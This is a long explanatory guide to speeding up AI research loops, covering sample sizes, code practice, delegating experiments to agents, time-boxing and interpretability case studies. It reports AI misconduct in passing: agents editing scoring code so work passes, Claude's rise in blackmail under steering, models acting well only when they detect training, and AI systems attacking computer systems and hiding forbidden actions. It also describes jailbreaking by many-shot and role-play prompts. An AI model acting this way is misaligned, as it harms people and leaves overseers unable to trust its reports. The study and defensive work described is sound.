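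Perez considers 1,000 test examples fairly safe and advises against using fewer than 300. Three hundred was the minimum for clean trends in some experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The examples should be a random sample. One commenter on Hughes and Perez's guide warned that some datasets come unshuffled, so the first 300 examples may differ from the rest.

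Perez also suggests saving time by using fewer or shorter examples in the prompt and by limiting the length of answers. If the program is meant to stop at a particular piece of text, it is worth checking that the model writes that text, because otherwise every answer runs to the maximum length. Shorter answers can change the behaviour being studied, especially if the model reasons before answering, so a researcher can first compare short and long answers on a few dozen questions.

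Perez suggested using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, or a Llama model with 7 billion weights instead of 65 billion. Those models are old now, but the idea still works. The same commenter often got a useful signal within minutes by training a one-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor. However, a small model may lack the ability being studied. If it can't detect that the user is mistaken, it can't help explain why a larger model detects the mistake and agrees anyway. Researchers can still use the small model to find most of the bugs before they switch to the larger one.

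For fine-tuning, Perez recommends methods that need less memory, so that a model fits on fewer or cheaper processors. One is LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical LoRA addition to it consists of two narrow matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

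Perez also suggests making fewer passes through the data, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. But the commenter considered fine-tuning runs on fewer than 1,000 examples uninformative, and advised trying at least that many before giving up on an idea. For reinforcement learning, the quickest way to save time is to try best-of-N sampling first.

Some delays are unrelated to the model. If a program spends two minutes preparing text and then crashes at the first training step, ten attempts to fix it waste 20 minutes. The commenter suggests making the program reach the likely crash point as quickly as possible. They also recommend estimating how long a run will take and what it will cost, then checking the estimate shortly after the run starts. A run that is ten times slower than expected may be using the wrong processor or the full dataset by mistake, which is better to discover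 in the first five minutes than the next morning.

### Loops that take minutes

Sixteen hours is a maximum, and many experiments can be much shorter. Nanda shared Hughes and Perez's guide with the people he mentors, but noted that not all of it applies to mechanistic interpretability. In that field, the time between experiments is often a few minutes or even seconds, and de-risking can make up almost an entire project. This is because many experiments use a model that somebody else has already trained. Saving its activations on a few hundred prompts takes one forward pass per prompt, and a linear probe then trains on them in seconds.

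To keep loops this short, Nanda stores results in a plain table that he can plot however he likes, instead of a fixed dashboard. He tests code on the smallest suitable model and trains on a little data first to look for early signs that the method works. For steps that still take a long time, such as training a sparse autoencoder, he recommends measuring progress during training so that researchers can stop a failing run early.

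When an experiment takes only a few minutes, computing time no longer limits researchers, and they can easily keep running small variations without asking whether they matter. An overnight run forces a pause. Nanda separates choosing what to do from doing it, and recommends stepping back at least once a day to check that the current task is still the most important one, with a longer review every week. He also suggests recording how time is spent, because inefficiencies are often easy to fix but hard to notice.

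### Quick notebooks first, solid code later

Speed also depends on how much care goes into the code. Hughes and Perez distinguish two modes of work. In de-risk mode, a researcher writes quick code to answer the most urgent question, usually in a notebook. A notebook holds code in separate blocks and keeps the data in memory, so the researcher can change and rerun one block without starting over. Documentation and thorough code reviews can wait. Perez does about 75 per cent of his work in this mode. About 50 lines in a notebook were enough to de-risk many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

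In extended project mode, team members move the code into organised scripts, write tests and review one another's changes to the core parts. The scripts save their progress so that a run can resume after an interruption, and they record the settings and code version.

Hughes and Perez recommend switching to extended mode once early experiments have shown that the idea is feasible and the project is about to need a lot of computing power or several collaborators. A project can start in extended mode if it needs complicated infrastructure from the beginning or if someone has already de-risked the idea.

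#### Switching too early or too late

Switching from a notebook to solid code too early wastes engineering work on ideas that fail. Suppose an idea has a 20 per cent chance of working, a notebook test takes 5 hours and solid code takes 40. Starting with solid code takes 40 hours whether or not the idea works, while testing in a notebook first and writing solid code only if the idea works takes 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 hours on average. Switching early also commits the researcher to a design before they know which parts will have to change.

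Switching from notebooks to scripts too late leads to bugs, and Hughes and Perez warn that a single bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of experiments. They say notebooks are notorious for bugs because people run the blocks out of order. For example, one block might remove unusable questions from a list of 500. If the researcher runs it, edits the rule and runs it again, the second run starts from the shortened list, which is missing any questions that the old rule removed but the new rule would have kept. The code on the screen looks correct, but it did not produce the result. Moving the code into a script that always runs from the top often exposes such mistakes.

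A rough calculation can help decide when reviewing code becomes worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the code contains a serious bug, c the chance that a review would catch it, R the time needed to repeat the work and t the time the review takes. The review saves time on average if

q × c × R > t.

With a 10 per cent chance of a bug, a 50 per cent chance of catching it and a three-hour review, R has to be more than 60 hours. A one-hour notebook experiment is far below this, and a month of runs by three people is far above it. The formula leaves out bugs that nobody finds, which lead to a false conclusion instead of a repeated experiment, so it understates the value of a review.

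Perez's rule is to favour speed until poor code noticeably slows the project down. This works for messy code, but it misses bugs that quietly change the results, because they don't slow the project down. A better signal is how much work it would take to repeat the next experiment, which a researcher can estimate before anything has gone wrong.

Rewriting code can also create bugs. In *Collaborating with Humans on Research Code*, Claude describes a case from its work as a coding assistant to a researcher named Clément. One of his collaborators could not understand how some faulty code had ever run. Claude compared old versions of the code and found that someone had accidentally deleted a function while reorganising it on 24 July, three days after the team had produced its results. Hughes and Perez recommend saving the identifier of the code version with every result, which would have made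 the bug much easier to trace. They also suggest keeping the scripts for each experiment in a dated folder, even if that means copying a lot of code. Both habits take so little time that they make sense in de-risk mode too.

### What AI agents change

Perez's weighting of what makes a strong collaborator reflects a time when people wrote most of the code themselves:

| Quality | Weight | What it includes |
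|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Testing a well-defined idea by the next day, running many experiments, designing minimal ones, asking for help when stuck |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Finding out why something fails, fixing it and choosing good next steps between meetings |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Choosing questions, approaches and measures, and running the right version first time |
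| High-level direction | 10% | Finding research ideas and judging which are important |
| Communication | 5% | Presenting results so that others understand them quickly |
| Other | 5% | Varies by person, such as being a helpful teammate |

The reader who asked whether Perez's tips still hold now that researchers have agents was referring mainly to the first row. If an agent can implement an idea within an hour, being able to do it by the next day no longer distinguishes one researcher from another. Whether the tips still hold depends on how much of the work agents can do without help.

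#### How often agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

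Delegating a task to an agent can save time even when the agent's success rate is below 50 per cent. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, describing it to an agent takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At the March success rate of 23 per cent, delegating takes 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.1 hours on average, slightly more than doing the task directly. At the October rate of 46 per cent, it takes 2.4 hours. Delegating breaks even at a success rate of 25 per cent. This assumes that checking catches every failure. A wrong result that the researcher believes can waste much more than three hours.

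*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Newcomers on small grants cannot afford to run agents on that scale, so OpenAI's results may overstate what they should expect.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, instead measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long they take people. In METR's original results this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

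Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. As Newsroom America explains, it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A researcher who delegates a task to an AI agent should therefore state exactly what counts as finished and provide a way to check it.

Evidence about whole organisations is less helpful for planning a single project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the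 evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the research process sped up.

#### Whether agents can choose the experiments

The reader also suggested that keeping direction and recognising useful findings had become the hard part. METR's results support this. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, whereas many research tasks start with a goal that somebody has already chosen. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

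A study of alignment training shows that agents can do well when the goal is measurable. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours of repeated attempts. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents.

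The agents in this comparison could repeatedly test and revise their ideas, while the people each contributed an idea without a series of results to improve it. Some of the agents' advantage may come from this short feedback loop. The study shows that agents with fast feedback can beat experienced people without it, but not how the two would compare if both had it.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier study that gave people more chances to revise their work, tested weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model's labels train a stronger one. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap. After five more days, Claude agents had recovered 97 per cent. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, equivalent to six or seven running around the clock, and cost about $18,000. But they worked with small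 models and a single score, the easiest situation for an agent.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is therefore most optimistic about automating alignment work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal proofs, and suggests using that work to help automate the rest safely. For someone planning a project, time spent turning a vague question into a good measurement is now worth more, because an agent can then do much of the remaining work.

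#### Is implementation speed still worth 45 per cent?

Perez's category covers more than writing code quickly. Agents can now do much of the coding and run many experiments in parallel, but designing the smallest experiment that answers a question and noticing when progress has stalled still depend largely on the person in charge. A revised version of the category would therefore put less weight on writing code and more on choosing the right version of an experiment and finding out why an experiment failed.

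Short loops matter as much as before, but agents shift some of the time from coding to checking. Suppose a loop used to take four hours of coding, two hours of running and one hour of interpretation. An agent reduces the coding to half an hour but adds an hour of checking. The loop now takes four and a half hours instead of seven, so it is only about one and a half times as fast even though coding is eight times as fast. Further gains have to come from shorter runs, where Perez's older tips apply, or from results that are easier to check.

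### Delegating an experiment and checking it

A researcher loses a day when an agent fails and reports the failure, but can spend the next month working in the wrong direction after a convincing report of a small or false gain. Someone who reads only the agent's summary misses the odd outputs and failed attempts that a researcher usually sees when running an experiment by hand.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model agrees less often with mistaken users if the prompt tells it to check the user's claim first. There are 500 questions with a mistaken user and 500 with a correct one. Combining the advice of Hughes and Perez, the commenter on their guide and Clément leads to a procedure like this:

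1. Write down the question, the expected result and what each possible result would change about the project.
2. Prepare the test questions and the scoring program, and prevent the agent from editing them.
3. Give the agent standing rules for the code, including that errors must stop the program.
4. Ask for a trial on ten questions, with an estimate of the time and cost of the full run.
5. Read all ten prompts and answers exactly as the model received and wrote them.
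6. Start the full run, with a separate script for each slow step and every input and output saved.
7. Recalculate the main result from the saved answers, and read a random sample of them, before reading the agent's report.
8. Compare the result with the expectation from step 1, and look for a bug if they differ greatly.

Protecting the scoring program matters even if the agent doesn't tend to cheat. An agent that runs into an error in the scoring code may fix it in a way that changes what counts as agreement, and the two prompts would then be scored by different rules.

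Clément's standing rules for Claude prohibit placeholder values and code that continues after an error. Suppose the model agrees with 40 per cent of mistaken users under both prompts, but 60 of the 500 requests with the new prompt fail. If the program records missing answers as "did not agree", it will count agreement in 176 of 500 requests, or 35 per cent. The new prompt will then appear to reduce agreement by five points even though it has no effect, an error the program would avoid by stopping at the first failed request.

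His other rules call for short code, checks on the dimensions of the data and small edits that are easy to review. According to Claude, specific prohibitions are more useful than general requests for clean code. A model's account of what helps it is weak evidence, but Clément developed the rules in response to actual problems and updates them whenever something new goes wrong.

The trial run on ten questions catches faults that affect nearly every answer, such as a missing instruction or a model whose reasoning is switched off. Finding rarer faults takes a larger sample. A researcher who reads 20 random answers has an 88 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in ten, but only a 33 per cent chance of seeing one that affects one in fifty. The researcher can look for rare faults more efficiently by sorting the saved answers, for example by length, and reading those at either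 end.

It also helps to include a condition with a known result. If the agent runs the original prompt twice under different names, the two scores should be nearly the same. If the prompt states that the user is wrong, agreement should fall almost to zero. Each test adds a few minutes of computing time, and a surprising score suggests a fault in the experiment before anyone interprets the main comparison.

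A second agent can review the code and try to reproduce the result from the saved answers without seeing the first agent's conclusions. This is quick and may find ordinary bugs, but two copies of one model can miss the same errors, so a person still needs to read the answers. The number of agents worth running at once therefore depends on how much a person can check. If each report takes an hour to check properly, someone who starts twelve experiments in the morning will either have unchecked reports left at the end of the day or start relying on the agents' summaries without checking them.

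## Deciding when to stop and when to build something more complex

A researcher who gets results every day also has to decide more often whether to continue with an idea. Continuing with a bad idea can waste months, and stopping too early can mean abandoning a good one that needed only another week.

### Setting a time limit on exploration

For projects driven by curiosity, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends setting a time limit in advance. Within that limit, researchers can follow whatever seems interesting, without a task to measure their progress. At the end, they look for a proxy task that can test what they think they have found. The team aims for two weeks, which it considers ambitious, and drops a direction that shows no sign of working by then. Slow experiments or research on new model architectures may justify a longer limit.

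If researchers have no proxy task when the exploration period ends, the team recommends extending it at most once, with a time limit. With two-week periods, a project has at most four weeks to find a way to test its insights. The team also advises stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is and whether the work has got sidetracked. At the end of the period, it helps to talk to someone outside the project.

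The proxy task can come from the findings. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks exploring why a model agrees with mistaken users, and finds a direction in its activations that seems to represent a wish to please. They could predict that steering against this direction will make the model agree less with mistaken users on new questions, without changing its answers to users who are correct. If the prediction holds, the team considers that better evidence than a claim made only in interpretability terms, such as that a feature seems to represent a wish to please.

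The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders, where it measured progress mainly by approximation error. This error reflects how much worse a model predicts text when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. The error fell, but the team did not know how small it had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team learned more from tests on concrete tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few features to handle new kinds of data better, but they mostly did not. The features were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. A check after two weeks would have helped little if the team had counted a falling error as progress.

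The time limit is also somewhat flexible. In an appendix, the team writes that researchers can treat it as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they decide this deliberately. They can also keep the problem and change the approach every two weeks. This is sensible but relies heavily on judgement, and someone who is fond of an idea can usually think of another way to try it. Beginners are probably better off keeping to the limit and allowing themselves only one extension.

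Beginners can also start with a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days and then reconsider the task. The team did this with records from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro. The team first looked for any strange behaviour and checked whether the model ever recognised that it was in a test. They found some awareness of testing and signs of frustration, such as the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". The team reported that its work on these records had been much less productive before it had a goal.

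According to the team, someone who has explored for several rounds without confirming anything interesting should consider a more focused project. Exploration requires more judgement about which results are worth pursuing, and a focused project is a way to develop that judgement.

### Finding out quickly that a direction is doomed

A time-box limits how much time a researcher can lose to a bad direction, but they may still spend the whole period on it. Nanda therefore suggests asking what the fastest way would be to find out if the direction is doomed. This applies the ordering rule for uncertain steps to the assumptions behind a single idea. If the researcher has a hypothesis, they can list the predictions they are most confident it makes and test them with the quickest experiments available. If they don't have one yet, they can test the assumptions that made the topic seem interesting.

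For example, a researcher might think that a model recognizes users' mistakes but agrees with the users anyway. If so, the model should be able to identify the same claims as false when asked about them neutrally in a new conversation. If it usually cannot, the explanation is probably wrong for those questions, and the researcher has learned this in ten minutes, before training a probe.

Nanda often prefers several rough experiments that approach a problem from different angles to one careful experiment. But he warns that changing direction has downsides, and that someone who constantly switches without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Some people need to get better at moving on, and others keep waiting for a perfect opportunity.

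### What a false stop costs

A quick test saves time by screening out bad projects, but it also screens out some good ones. A hypothetical example shows how many good ideas a test can reject before it does more harm than good.

Suppose a full attempt at an idea takes 10 days and 30 per cent of ideas work. Without a test, each success takes 10 / 0.3 = 33 days on average. Suppose a one-day test passes 90 per cent of the ideas that would work and 20 per cent of those that wouldn't. It passes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41 per cent of all ideas, so the average idea takes 1 + 0.41 × 10 = 5.1 days. Since 27 per cent of ideas pass the test and work, each success now takes 5.1 / 0.27 = 19 days on average.

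If the test passes only 30 per cent of good ideas, the researcher spends even less time on each idea, but each success takes 37 days, which is longer than with no test. The table gives the average results for ten ideas.

| Test | Days spent | Successes | Days per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.0 | 33 |
| Passes 90% of good ideas | 51 | 2.7 | 19 |
| Passes 60% of good ideas | 42 | 1.8 | 23 |
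| Passes 30% of good ideas | 33 | 0.9 | 37 |

In general, let g be the share of ideas that work, T the time for a full attempt and t the time for the test. If the test passes good ideas with probability s and bad ones with probability f, the time per success is

(t + T × (g × s + (1 − g) × f)) / (g × s).

This is less than T/g, the time without a test, when

s > f + t / ((1 − g) × T).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 1/7, so the break-even point is about 34 per cent. A test that took no time would only need to pass good ideas more often than bad ones. The longer the test takes, the larger the difference between the two pass rates has to be.

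The calculation assumes that the researcher has an endless supply of equally promising ideas and can switch between them without losing time. Someone with only ten ideas and plenty of time might prefer to try them all, because the better test would leave them with 2.7 successes instead of 3. If each new idea needs two days of reading and preparation, the time per success rises to 40 days without a test, 26 with the better test and 59 with the worst one. The break-even point rises from 34 to 49 per cent. A harsh test does the most damage when switching takes a long time, which supports Nanda's warning.

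#### Reducing false stops

Some tests reject good ideas because they use too few examples. Suppose a good idea raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, and a bad one leaves it at 60. The researcher tests the old and new methods on separate random samples of questions and continues if the new method scores at least five points higher. With 50 questions per method, this rule passes about 70 per cent of good ideas and 30 per cent of bad ones. With 500, it passes about 95 and 5 per cent. If both tests take a day, the larger one reduces the time per success from 25 days to 15. The extra questions may add only a few minutes of computing time, so there is little reason to use fewer.

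Using several tests can lead a researcher to drop more good ideas. If three independent tests each pass 90 per cent of good ideas, and the researcher drops an idea after any failure, only about 73 per cent (0.9³) of good ideas survive. When one test fails and two succeed, it is usually better to find out why they disagree than to drop the idea.

Researchers rarely know how often their test would reject a good idea, but they can get some indication by trying the test on a method that should work. For instance, if explicitly telling a model to correct the user makes it agree less often in a thorough experiment but not in the one-day version, the one-day version is too insensitive to rule out weaker methods. This check takes little time and can keep researchers from discarding good ideas.

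### When a complex method is justified

Sometimes the time runs out before simple methods have solved a problem that is still important. Method minimalism allows for new methods in this situation, and Google DeepMind's team considers developing them a high priority. It is most interested in projects whose researchers have already tried different methods on a well-chosen proxy task and found the standard ones insufficient. The researchers should then investigate what is wrong with the existing methods, use what they learn to design a better one, and compare it with the old ones as baselines.

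Explaining the failure helps to show what an additional component would have to do. In the earlier example, steering against agreement raised accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent when the user was mistaken but lowered it from 95 to 65 per cent when the user was correct. A larger set of steering vectors might have the same problem. A more promising approach would be to steer only when a probe detects that the user is mistaken.

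Before building this, the researcher can estimate its ceiling by using the correct labels to decide when to steer. Accuracy would then be 70 per cent for mistaken users and 95 per cent for correct ones. The average would be 82.5 per cent instead of 67.5, so the combination could gain at most 15 points. With a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, average accuracy would be 76.5 per cent, a gain of 9 points, assuming the probe's errors are unrelated to how the model responds to steering. The researcher can weigh that gain against the work of adding a second component. They should also include a good prompt as a baseline, because an instruction to correct only false claims might achieve the same result.

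The team also warns against overfitting to small samples while improving a method, so it is worth keeping some questions for a final test.

#### Concept ablation

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang reached a more complex method in this way during a MATS project supervised by members of the Google DeepMind team. They wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning data containing a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a highly capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them.

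The proxy task was to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. The researcher therefore has no clean examples to keep and cannot add any. This makes the task suitable for testing a method that works on the model's internals, because researchers would otherwise try better data first.

Casademunt and Juang tried several methods that did not work. One was to remove the parts of the gradients that pointed in the direction of an unwanted concept. Gradients determine how training changes the model. They also tried different datasets for the proxy task. They finally chose concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

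If a concept corresponds to a single direction u of length 1, the program replaces the activations h with

h − (h·u)u.

The term h·u measures how far the activations extend along u, and the subtraction reduces this to zero. For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If a concept covers several perpendicular directions, the program subtracts the part along each one. Training is then less likely to make the model rely on the concept, because later layers no longer receive it in this form.

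Suppose a model is trained to correct mistaken users, and every mistaken user in the training data writes "I'm pretty sure". The model could learn to disagree whenever it sees these words. If the researcher removes the directions that represent them, the model has to reduce its loss another way, ideally by checking whether the claim is true. But the researcher first has to find the right directions. If the model also represents the phrase elsewhere, it may still learn the cue, and if the directions overlap with useful information, it may learn the task less well.

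One use of the method was to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. To evaluate this use, a researcher would need to compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with removing the same number of random directions. They should also check that the model still learns the intended task, since a method that stopped all learning would prevent the misbehaviour too.

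The goal and the basic form of the proxy task stayed the same throughout the project, although the datasets and methods changed. A fixed goal makes it easier to give up on a method, because the researcher can put the next one through the same test and see whether it does better. Google DeepMind calls its account a stylised history, so the actual sequence was probably less orderly.

### Exploring without a set task

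According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic instead takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and prefills until they understand what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful before that, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

The work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The rise in blackmail was informative partly because the team had not been trying to produce it. If they had searched for the vector that caused the most blackmail, they might have found one that simply made the model behave badly. It made sense to measure whether steering suppressed awareness of testing, but the team had to measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising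 for it.

#### The Assistant project

Christina Lu led another of these projects under Lindsey's supervision. It began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the helpful character a chatbot normally plays. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

They instructed three open models to play 275 characters, among them a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded the answers in which the model did not take on the character and averaged the activations from the rest. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most.

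In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' default character, the Assistant, was within 3 per cent of the full range from one end. On the next nine directions, it was between 27 and 50 per cent of the range from the nearest end. Characters therefore seemed to differ mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant.

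Lu and colleagues then defined what they call the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activations for the default character minus the average for the other characters. This difference of means worked as well as the principal component in their interventions, and they recommend it for other models. They could have computed it on the first day of the project, but only if they had guessed that this was the right comparison, so the exploration was mainly useful for finding what to compare.

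The team could then set itself measurable tasks. One used 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89 per cent of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5 per cent of the same kinds of request without the role-play. To reduce this, the researchers kept the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, they replaced h with

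h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position they allow. If τ is 10 and the activations are at 6, the formula adds 4v and moves them to 10. If they are already at 13, nothing changes. This differs from ordinary steering, which changes the activations every time.

With the best settings, the method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models for which Lu and colleagues report this result. Performance did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a large improvement, but a model that gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of the prompts would still do so for about 32 per cent. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

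The axis was also useful for studying ordinary conversations. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their nature as AI. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models play a character in their first answer and then made a harmful request. The first answer's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the request, which accounts for only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Distance from the Assistant is a warning sign rather than a measure of harm, because an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

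#### Who can afford to explore this way

A month or two without a clear goal is equal to at least two two-week time-boxes, so strict limits might have ended the project early. Google DeepMind's team accepts that setting a proxy task from the start might have led nowhere. The team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at such work, but gives two reasons why few others should copy it. First, Lindsey's team is among the first to examine the internals of new frontier models and has access to private training data, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Second, its members are very good at judging which leads to follow.

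The first reason fits the work on Sonnet 4.5 better than the Assistant project, which used models whose weights anyone can download. In that project, judgement or an experienced supervisor probably mattered more. A newcomer with a good mentor may therefore be able to explore for longer than Google DeepMind's rule suggests, even without special access. Still, two successful projects are weak evidence about how often this approach works, because unsuccessful explorations are less likely to become well known.

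Lindsey's team has since taken on more work that begins with a definite question. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. In these investigations, the researchers have to explain why the model acted as it did. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

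### Planning and rare discoveries

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that asking how research will have an impact or whether it will pay off within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before thinking of them. The team had already answered a similar objection in the post's appendix. They agreed that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that some researchers should pursue it, but disagreed about how many. They expected the field to have too much of this work already, because researchers enjoy it, and thought many researchers stick with unproductive ideas for too long. They thought the difficulty was recognising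 the great ideas.

Quick tests can be worthwhile even when a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest, but they do harm if they reject those exceptional ideas much more often than ordinary ones. In the false-stop calculation, suppose 19 out of 20 working ideas are worth 1 unit each and the twentieth is worth 50. Without a test, 100 days of work produce about 10 units on average. A one-day test that passes 90 per cent of both ordinary and exceptional ideas raises this to 18. If the test passes only 30 per cent of the exceptional ideas, the total falls to just under 10, although each success still takes only 19 days. Such a gap is plausible when exceptional ideas need new tools or take longer to show results. Nobody can easily measure how often this happens, because researchers seldom return to the ideas they abandoned.

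The interpretability researcher David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, defended long-term science by comparing it with Galileo's use of the telescope. Venice's senators valued Galileo's improved telescope for spotting distant ships. Pointing it at the sky had no practical use, but it revealed the moons of Jupiter. One reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, since Galileo had long been thinking about the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised his account to include the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Like Lu's team, Galileo had a question before he had a measurable task, and he could tell that the moons were relevant when he saw them. For a researcher who wants to explore beyond the usual time limit, a question of this kind is a better reason to continue than interest in a technique.

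## Checking whether a quick result is real

An idea that passes a quick test may still be wrong, because the test may have used too few examples, a prompt that happened to work, or buggy code. Researchers can accept that risk while deciding what to try next, but they need better evidence before they build on a result or publish it.

### How much evidence each stage needs

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda describes stages of research that require increasingly strong evidence. After choosing a problem, a researcher explores it to gain information, and at this stage a single prompt or a few odd answers can be worth following up. Nanda doesn't mind believing something false for a while, as long as he keeps getting new and varied results that would expose the mistake. But he warns against settling on the first plausible explanation while some observations still don't fit it.

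The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count against it. At this stage, Nanda wants quantitative evidence. If researchers have to rely on individual cases, he recommends picking them at random, because people easily choose cases that support their hypothesis without noticing. But one solid example is enough to show that something exists.

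He also asks how likely an observation would be under each rival hypothesis. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake about an obscure battle. It may have learned the facts but defer to the user, or it may never have learned them. It might agree 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, so the agreement multiplies the odds of the first explanation by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Asking about the battle neutrally is more informative. If a model that has learned the facts would answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and one that hasn't would do so 20 per cent of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds of the first explanation by 4.5.

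Distilling means reducing the findings to a few claims and supporting each one well enough to persuade a sceptical reader. This takes more evidence than convincing oneself, because the reader has not seen the many small results that convinced the researcher. Nanda asks for sanity checks, statistical robustness and strong baselines. He usually tells his mentees to start writing a month before a conference deadline, because researchers often discover while writing that an experiment is missing.

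Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough, though this is his opinion and not a survey result. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for the results and the researchers never tested it.

### What a small sample can miss

Perez's first step is to send 10 to 100 messages in a chat window. If a model does something in 1 per cent of its answers, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that 100 answers will contain no example. A session with no examples is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is uncommon, but weak evidence that it never happens.

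A sample also gives only an approximate rate. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a rate p, measured on n independent examples, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Examples | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour completely | Margin of error for a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 22 points |
| 100 | 37% | 10 points |
| 300 | 5% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples, so Perez's minimum of 300 is enough to detect a large effect but not a difference of a few percentage points.

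When comparing two prompts, a researcher can get more out of the same number of questions by running both prompts on each one. Suppose a model agrees with 150 of 300 mistaken users under the old prompt and 135 under the new one, a fall of 5 points. If each prompt had its own 300 questions, the margin of error for the difference would be 8 points, and the fall could easily be chance. With the same questions, only those on which the answer changed matter. If 25 answers changed from agreement to disagreement and 10 changed the other way, the margin is

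1.96 × √(25 + 10 − (25 − 10)²/300) / 300,

or 3.8 points. The fall is then larger than the margin.

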